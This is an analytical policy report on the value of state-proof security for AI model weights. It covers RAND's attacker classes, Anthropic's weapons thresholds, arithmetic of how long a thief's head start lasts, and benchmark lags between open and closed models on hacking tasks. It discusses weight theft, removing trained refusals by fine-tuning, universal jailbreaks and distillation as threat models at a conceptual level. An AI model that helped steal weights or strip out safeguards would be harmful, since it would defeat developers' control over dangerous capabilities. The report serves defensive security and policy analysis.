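# What state-proof security for AI model weights is worth when capabilities spread within months

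## Model weights, theft by states, and the link to weapons thresholds

State-proof security for AI model weights is protection that would probably stop even a top-priority effort by a leading state to steal a trained AI model. It matters to AI policy because some developers expect their models to become useful to people building weapons of mass destruction. These developers have committed to protecting a model against a certain class of thief once it could give a certain amount of help with such weapons.

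However, rivals catch up with the company that first reaches an AI capability, some of them publish their models for anyone to download, and large states have their own laboratories. A state that steals a model may therefore only get capabilities some months earlier than it would have anyway. Informed people disagree about how much those months are worth and whether preventing the theft justifies the cost. Some think strong security is losing its value, while others think it is about to matter more than ever.

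### What a thief gets

A large language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies which calculations the computer performs and in what order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The developer finds them through training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned.

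Training is the expensive step in producing and using an AI model. In 2024 the US research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues whose vocabulary much of the field has since adopted. It cites reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), according to the same report.

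Someone who copies a model's weights doesn't have to pay for training, collect the data or do the research. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. Weights that take up terabytes won't run on a laptop, but a state would have little trouble running them. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, calls the result "immediate, deployable capability". It contrasts this with a stolen research idea, such as a better training method, which can remain useful across several generations of models, but only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use it.

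Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. People reach a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can screen, log or block it, and can cut off a customer altogether. These controls don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own machines. The model may still refuse some requests, since developers train refusals into the weights, but a thief can train them out again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) refers to the "likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning", meaning a short round of further training.

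Anyone may lawfully download, run and modify an open-weight model, while getting the weights of a closed model this way requires theft. The developer cannot recall an open model after publishing it, and RAND observes that "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". The argument from diffusion extends this point from copies of one model to a different model with the same abilities: if a weapons programme can download something as helpful as the closed model, then guarding the closed model gains little against that programme. The extended argument is weaker because two models never match exactly and the open one arrives later.

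### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system should withstand, from OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). A system reaches a level if it should hold against the class with the same number. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, industry specialists and employees of the leading AI companies, and looked for evidence of real break-ins. They identified 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed raids, and had experts score how feasible each would be for each class. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond criminals and lone hackers but within reach of states.

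| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Who runs such operations | Level that should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
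| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their ordinary work | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5 |

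The last two rows cover states. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 is for the few targets that a leading state wants most. An OC5 operation has ten times the workforce of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget. A company at SL4 could fairly say that it was secure against most state hacking, but it would probably still lose its weights if a leading state made them a top priority. It might not notice the theft, since most advanced intrusions run for years before anyone discovers them. "State-proof" means the stricter standard, roughly SL5.

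Any number attached to "probably", such as an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding out for two years, would be a judgement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions reflect this disagreement. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones.

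RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice cannot protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and a commercial model has to be online because customers use it at all hours. Engineers still had to develop several of the measures on the SL5 list, although the list excluded any that would need novel research. RAND thought a developer would probably need help from the national security community to put all of them in place.

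That verdict dates from mid-2024 and still seems to hold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales unchanged in 2026 and extend them from weights to research ideas. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* deals mainly with buildings, hardware and other items that take years to arrange, and its premise is that keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". Companies do not publish where they stand on the scale. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4. This is one person's undated estimate, but nothing in the other documents contradicts it.

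### From weapons thresholds to security standards

A weapons threshold is the level of help with a weapon at which a developer must add safeguards. Which safeguards make sense depends on whom the model helps. A novice with an undergraduate science degree needs the model to supply nearly all the expertise, and the concern is that many more people could then attempt an attack. A team of trained biologists needs help only where it would otherwise get stuck. A state programme already has staff, money and laboratories, so a model adds something only if it can do what they cannot or work much faster than they can. The state can also call on an intelligence service, which makes theft of the weights a central concern.

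Anthropic's 2025 policy applied this reasoning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its novice threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. A model that reaches it needs Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards. ASL-3 security has to hold against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers running broad, untargeted campaigns. It does not have to hold against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the ground that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to the harm they can do.

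Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, applied the same reasoning to insiders and removed sophisticated ones from the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the novice scenario involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get this access through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats all of a model's refusals) than through theft by one of a small number of employees.

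The exemption for states makes sense only while the model is of little use to them. Version 2.1, in force from 31 March 2025, had therefore added a threshold for models that are of more use to states (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 defines that threshold, CBRN-4, as "The ability to substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". It specifies in brackets that these programmes have relevant expert teams, and gives as examples designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes and dramatically lowering technical barriers. The entry for the required safeguards consists of two sentences: "We expect this threshold will require the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards ..."

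Anthropic had thus linked help for state weapons programmes to a security standard that it had not yet described. It came closest to describing the standard under another threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, where it says in parentheses that ASL-4 security "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Since both entries name the same standard, CBRN-4 can reasonably be read as requiring protection against states. But "state-level" could mean OC4 or OC5, and Anthropic cites the RAND report as guidance for ASL-3 without equating its levels with RAND's. If ASL-4 meant SL5, a model that crossed the threshold would have needed protection that RAND considered unachievable. Under SL4, a leading state that badly wanted the model would still probably have got it. The ambiguity remained until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

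It is also unclear which states would benefit most from stealing a CBRN-4 model. An appendix gives a working definition of CBRN-4 as a model that must enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. That fits a country with modest expertise, which is not obviously among the few that can run an OC5 operation. The states best able to steal the model may be the ones whose own weapons scientists need it least. They could still pass it on or want it for another purpose, so this mismatch does not defeat the case for SL5. Taken alone, though, the CBRN-4 threshold more directly supports something like SL4.

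The baseline for Anthropic's novice threshold is the most important detail for the question of diffusion. Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. According to a footnote, the aim is to measure risk relative to the world as it was in 2023. This is a sensible way to find out whether AI has made the world more dangerous, but it does not measure what a theft would add, because a state that steals a model in 2026 also has every model that other companies have sold or published since 2023.

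Anthropic did make some room for this. Another developer might pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. According to another footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This concedes the principle behind the argument from diffusion, that protection is worth less once the same capability is available unprotected elsewhere. But the guarded model may be the only one of its kind for a while, and a state that stole it on the first day would have the capability before others caught up. How useful is it to deny a state those months if others will soon have the same capability anyway?

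## How to work out what preventing a theft is worth

How much a state gains from stealing model weights depends on how far the theft advances it beyond where it would otherwise have been, and for how long. Whether a developer should pay to prevent the theft also depends on how much the added security would reduce its likelihood. A simple model can combine these quantities. It is illustrative and uses round numbers, so it shouldn't be used to set a security budget, but it helps explain the disagreement over state-proof security.

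### The head start

A thief's head start runs from the date on which it can use the stolen file to the date on which it would have had the same capability anyway:

head start = date of the earliest alternative − date on which the stolen file is usable

The alternative may come from the state's own laboratories, an open-weight release or some other source, whichever comes first. If it is available before the thief has the stolen model running, the theft gives no head start.

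Suppose a company releases a model in month 0 and an open-weight model matches it in month 6. A state with strong laboratories would have its own equivalent in month 3 and would need one month to get a stolen copy running. A state without such laboratories would have to wait for the open-weight model. It also has fewer chips and engineers, so it would need two months to get a stolen copy running.

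| | State with strong laboratories | State that relies on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest alternative | Month 3 (own laboratory) | Month 6 (open-weight release) |
| Copy stolen on release day is usable | Month 1 | Month 2 |
| Head start | 2 months | 4 months |
| Head start if stolen three months before release | 5 months | 7 months |

The state that relies on open-weight models gains twice as much time from a release-day theft. It may also be worse at stealing, which would limit the damage, but a state that lags in building models can still have capable hackers. Russia does, and *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee's short list of thieves' possible motives, uses it as an example of a state with too few chips to compete with OpenAI in serving a model to customers. Among capable thieves, a state with a strong intelligence service and weak laboratories would gain the longest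 head start.

The last row of the table matters because companies use their models internally before selling them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of AI firms that try to slow down, includes a "deployment lag" between a firm's internal capability and what outsiders can observe. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. A thief inside the firm's network would gain the same extra months, and a comparison that starts at the release date leaves them out. Banerjee considers access before release one of the better reasons for a state to steal weights, mainly if the model speeds up AI research. A state with strong laboratories gains less, because those laboratories have unreleased models too. For such a state, month 3 in the table should be the month when its laboratory has a working equivalent, which may be well before the laboratory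 publishes one.

Other sources are harder to date. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (The Business Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba drew more than 151 million exchanges from its Claude models between May and July. Alibaba did not immediately respond. If distillation brings a rival level sooner, it shortens the head start without anyone stealing the weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that distillation is a full substitute for having the weights. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, which he hadn't seen anyone demonstrate conclusively, R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

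Anthropic also described operators in China, Russia and Yemen who used Claude, without stealing it, to develop weapons software or to support intelligence gathering and procurement for weapons programmes. Anthropic says it disrupted the misuse it found. Where a state can get such help undetected, it already has the capability, and a theft mainly adds secrecy and access that nobody can cut off. A theft gives the full head start only for the kinds of help that the developer's safeguards block.

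### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

How much a few months are worth also depends on what the security is for. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two kinds of policy aim. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. A frontier target concerns the most capable systems at any given time.

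Diffusion affects these differently because training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing a given level of performance gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has reached it. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium required for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, with less and less effect.

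Toner argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely, partly by locking down weights. She thinks this would be ineffective and would damage freedom, although she values a delay because defenders can use it to prepare. Her argument is about terrorists, but it also applies to a state that needs only a fixed level of capability. Once a weapons programme has any model above the threshold it needs, stealing more of them adds nothing for that purpose, so security can deny it at most one head start.

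Toner says the argument "does not apply to anything related to frontier targets". If the aim is to keep a rival state from matching the leader, it matters little that last year's capability is now cheap, because the leader has moved on. Toner also excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control. She finds that many people who talk about nonproliferation, when pressed a little, want something closer to her own view, such as delaying open releases by a year or two or stopping China from stealing US frontier models.

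In practice the two targets can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's weapons thresholds were fixed capabilities, but there were several, and each new one begins a new head start. If dangerous capabilities keep appearing at the frontier every few months, a developer that wants to guard each of them while it is rare has to guard its newest model all the time, which amounts to a frontier target. Much of the disagreement about state-proof security seems to be about how many thresholds to expect. Someone who pictures a single threshold, which everyone else crosses soon after the first company, will think strong security is poor value, while someone who expects a long series will value it much more.

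### One stolen file and continuing theft

To put numbers on this, suppose that the capability of the best closed model grows by g points a month on some index, and that the thief's best alternative trails it by L months. At any moment the alternative is then gL points below the frontier. A state that steals the newest model, and can use it at once, starts with an advantage of gL points over what it would otherwise have had. The stolen file never improves, while the alternative climbs towards it by g points a month. After t months the advantage is

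g(L − t)

which reaches zero when t equals L. On a graph the advantage forms a triangle of height gL and length L, so the thief's total gain is

gL²/2

in point-months, where one point-month is one index point of advantage for one month.

A reasonable value for g comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. The top score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. A reasonable value for L is six months, the low end of the range in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, from October 2026. Because this g is for general capability and this L is for hacking, their product is rough at best. With these values, the thief starts 7.2 points ahead, slightly less than the gap of about 8 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its total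 gain is 1.2 × 36 / 2 = 21.6 point-months.

The lag enters this formula twice, because a shorter lag gives the thief both a smaller advantage and less time to use it. Halving the lag to three months therefore quarters the total, to 5.4, while halving g, the pace of progress, would only halve it. An error in the lag thus changes the result more than an equally large error in g, and the lag is harder to measure. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public with private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models "almost by a factor of two". If the true lag were 12 months instead of six, a single theft would give the thief 86.4 point-months.

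Delay also matters a lot. If the thief takes two months to get the stolen model running, only four months of the triangle remain, and the total falls from 21.6 to 9.6. So when the lag is short, security that only slows a thief down can be worth having, even if the thief eventually gets the file.

Now suppose the state has lasting access to the developer's network and steals every new model as it appears. Its copy no longer goes out of date, so it stays gL points above the alternative for as long as the thefts continue. Over T months, the state gains gLT point-months. With the same inputs and T = 12, the gain is 7.2 × 12 = 86.4 point-months, four times the gain from a single theft.

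| Lag | Advantage at the start | One theft | Every new model for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6 points | 5.4 point-months | 43.2 point-months |
| 6 months | 7.2 points | 21.6 point-months | 86.4 point-months |
| 12 months | 14.4 points | 86.4 point-months | 172.8 point-months |

When capabilities spread faster, every kind of theft is worth less, but the value of a single stolen file falls much faster than the value of continuing access. A year of access is worth twice as much as one file with a 12-month lag, and eight times as much with a three-month lag. Heavy spending to protect one model therefore buys protection that quickly loses value, whereas security that carries over from one model to the next protects the company's lead.

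Protecting the lead may also do harm by encouraging states to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a winner whose weights are easy to steal doesn't stay ahead for long, so better security would make winning more valuable. The post presents this effect as plausible, but doesn't claim that it is likely or that it outweighs the benefits.

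Brundage lists needing to succeed only once among the attackers' advantages, which is right for a fixed capability. But to stay level with the frontier, attackers have to keep succeeding, and it is unclear how often a state could. Banerjee suggests that companies would tighten their security after a theft, so attackers might get only "one chance", but he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. According to RAND, advanced intrusions usually go unnoticed for a long time, which makes many chances more likely.

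For the same reason, detection matters more against continuing theft than against a single theft. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical model of attacks on software flaws, also counts an attacker's gain per unit of time, and it distinguishes preventing a compromise from limiting how long it lasts. The defender in that model can end a compromise by repairing the flaw, but no repair can undo the theft of a file, so the advantage from a single theft lasts until diffusion ends it. If the theft is continuing, a developer that finds the intruder and shuts it out in month 4 limits the year's gain to 50.4 point-months instead of 86.4 (28.8 from the thefts and 21.6 from the last file as it ages).

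These totals rest on assumptions that may well fail. The straight-line assumption is the easiest to check. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. At 1.2 points a month, a four-month lag should produce a gap of only 4.8 points. The measured gap is larger probably because models arrive in jumps. The lag would look short beside the gap if it counts back to the first closed model that did at least as well as the open one, and that model did much better. A triangle with the measured gap and lag has an area of 16 point-months, against 9.6 from the formula, so the formula's result may be two-fifths too low. The jumps also mean that thefts differ a lot in value. Epoch's 90 per cent prediction interval for a record-setting model at the start of October 2026 ran from 163 to 172 points, a range wider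 than the thief's whole starting advantage in the example.

Adding up point-months also treats every point and every month as equally useful. A small difference in general ability could decide whether a model helps with a particular weapon, or it could make no difference. Some gains also last longer than the advantage itself. A state that needs the stolen model for only a month to finish a design still has the design after everyone else catches up. If the stolen model speeds up the thief's own AI research, the thief's laboratories would be further along in month L than they would have been without the theft. In both cases gL²/2 is too low, perhaps by a lot.

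The figure for continuing theft could instead overstate what weight security protects, because rivals can learn from a leader without its weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that less ambitious operations than stealing weights may still erase a substantial part of a leader's lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) found that better training methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Such leaks shorten L however well the developer guards its weights.

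### Why one secure laboratory changes little

A state that wants a frontier model can steal it from any laboratory that has one. Suppose four laboratories are equally capable and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that all four avoid theft is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 93.8 per cent. If one laboratory cuts its risk to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is still 1 − (0.95 × 0.5³), or 88.1 per cent.

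| Laboratories that cut their yearly risk to 5% | Chance that at least one of the four loses its weights |
|---|---|
| None | 93.8% |
| One | 88.1% |
| Two | 77.4% |
| Three | 57.1% |
| All four | 18.5% |

The first of the four laboratories lowers the overall risk by about 6 percentage points, and each additional one lowers it by nearly twice as much as the one before, up to about 39 points for the last. If a breach at any of the four gives the state one file worth 21.6 point-months, the first laboratory's effort saves an average of 1.2 point-months a year, and the same effort by all four saves 16.2.

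The percentages are invented, though not implausible. A risk of 5 per cent a year means a 90 per cent chance of holding out for two years, which is a demanding but natural reading of "state-proof". The 50 per cent is harder to defend, because the odds depend so much on the attacker. For one attack route, exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs the model, RAND put an amateur's chance of success below 20 per cent and a top cyber state's above 80 per cent. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the Financial Times has since reported that both companies are at or just below RAND's level 3. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the report. If it is right, a leading state that made these companies a top priority would probably have a better than 50 per cent chance of success.

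This weakest-link effect helps to explain Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy but was giving his own views, applied similar reasoning to security in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed programmes within about two years, except by pausing AI development or doing something with a similar effect. He thought that might be worthwhile if the rest of the industry were certain to do the same, but he did not consider that plausible.

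Measures that every company can adopt are also worth more by this calculation. Brundage would like governments and philanthropists to pay for some of them, including secure, openly documented software that lets employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy its weights. He notes that companies already share a lot of software, which exposes them to the same risks.

Those shared risks undermine the assumption of independence. Suppose all four laboratories depend on the same component, and a state gets into all of them if it finds a flaw in that component and otherwise into none. If the state has a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance of at least one theft is 50 per cent, rather than the 93.8 per cent it would be if the risks were independent. Replacing the component at one laboratory doesn't lower this figure, because the other three remain exposed. If all four replace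 it with something that fails 5 per cent of the time, the risk falls to 5 per cent.

Thieves also respond to what defenders do. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how much effort to make, so the chance of a breach depends on both choices. A state that finds one laboratory well defended could send its hackers to the other three. If that raised their risk from 50 to 60 per cent each, the chance of at least one theft would be 93.9 per cent, and securing the first laboratory would not have reduced the overall risk. But effort reduces the attacker's net gain in that paper, and the attacker benefits only while its exploit works, so a smaller prize should attract less effort. A short lag could therefore deter states from expensive operations, and the expected loss would then shrink even faster than L².

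The assumption that matters most is that the four laboratories are equally capable. Suppose instead that one leads the other three by three months and open-weight models by six. If only the leader is secure, a thief that relies on open-weight models can steal only a runner-up's model. That model is 3.6 points better than the open-weight alternative, where the leader's would have been 7.2 points better, and its advantage lasts three months instead of six. A theft then brings 5.4 point-months instead of 21.6, so securing the leader alone removes three-quarters of the thief's gain. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. If "a few" means three, securing only the leader greatly reduces what a thief can gain, but it has almost no effect if the lead is close to zero.

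## How far rivals and open-weight models trail the frontier

How much a thief gains depends on how far the leading company is ahead of its rivals and how far open-weight models are behind. Several evaluators have measured the lag of open-weight models, but hardly anyone has measured the lag between companies. Nobody seems to have published either lag for biological and chemical weapons.

To measure a lag, an evaluator gives an open-weight model a set of tasks, finds a closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. Most results for 2026 fall between four and seven months. The value of a single theft varies about threefold across this range, because it rises with the square of the lag. At 1.2 index points a month, a stolen file is worth 9.6 point-months if the lag is four months and 29.4 if it is seven. Evaluators couldn't measure the lag on some of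 the hardest tasks, because the open-weight models couldn't do them yet.

### General ability

Broad capability indices give the shortest estimates of the lag. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) raised this to four months and 8 points, the figures used earlier in this report. Both estimates compare only released models. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*, Epoch warns that closed laboratories keep their most advanced models out of the comparison, so the true lag is probably longer. The same article gives a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points for the newer estimate. The older estimate is at the edge of that interval, so the apparent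 growth could be noise.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), implies a longer lag. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI thinks it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of test, as the scores, in per cent, show.

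| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to public software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
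| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

All four models get nearly full marks on the science questions, so GLM-5.2's apparent parity with the frontier there is little evidence of equal ability. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scores about half as much as Mythos Preview. PortBench is the only one of these tests that CAISI keeps private, so developers can't train on its problems. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI, using its own uncontaminated software test, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

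This supports the earlier suggestion that public benchmarks make the gap look too small. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, goes further and treats an open model's benchmark scores as a ceiling on how good it is. He thought a lag of four to seven months was arguable, but only if one ignored Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had at first restricted to selected organisations, and counted from public release. Neither condition makes sense for theft, since a thief would take a restricted or unreleased model just as readily.

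### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

The most detailed public comparison of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

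GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI says this held at all four difficulty levels, although the highest level has only eight tasks, which is not many for comparing models. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it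 lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain a plan for that long.

AISI's headline lag of four to seven months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2. It understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse on the range than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability, so V4-Pro must have trailed the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks.

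In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by six to ten months. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed on the short tasks, but the evidence comes from a handful of models.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker on a fixed budget could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. If repeated attempts help, the lag is shorter at equal cost than at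 equal token counts. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

Other measurements of hacking ability give similar lags. CAISI's own tests put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which is again a lag of four months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they complete half the time, and found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. The last section's example used the lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

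| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, to October 2025 | General ability | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Best available, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 | CAISI |
| Releases of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* |
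| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several benchmarks | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a network | Just under 7 | AISI |
| V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| V4-Pro | Long attack on a network | More than 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 | Barry |

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Some commentators think open models have already caught up with the frontier, as Uren (2026) claimed in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Tests of how well models find software flaws give this view some support.

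In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and five closed models on web applications with 14 planted flaws each. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the DeepSeek model found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86 per cent. The DeepSeek model cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with between $9.54 and $31.85 for the closed models.

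Of the 14 flaws, 93 per cent is 13 and 86 per cent is 12, so first place depended on a single flaw. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview. All the models worked inside A Security's own four-agent system, which gave each the same 100 leads to follow. This is a reasonable way to choose a model for that system, but it is weaker evidence of what a model could do unaided.

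Epoch AI explains in an article on Mythos that attackers who find a flaw still need an exploit, such as an input that corrupts a program's memory in a way that lets them run their own code. Epoch combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that ability.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, focuses on this step. A model receives a version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch for a known flaw in it. The model then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 flaws and gives credit for 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

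*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot later published the model's weights, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models averaged 20. A score of zero out of 41 is unlikely if the true success rate is above about 7 per cent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

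The two institutes did not convert this gap into months. They could not have done so for arbitrary code execution, because a lag can be measured only once the open model catches up, and Kimi K3 had not. They called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

The evaluators also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests. This makes the gap larger than ordinary customers would notice, but it is the right comparison for a theft, because a thief would run the stolen model without those filters.

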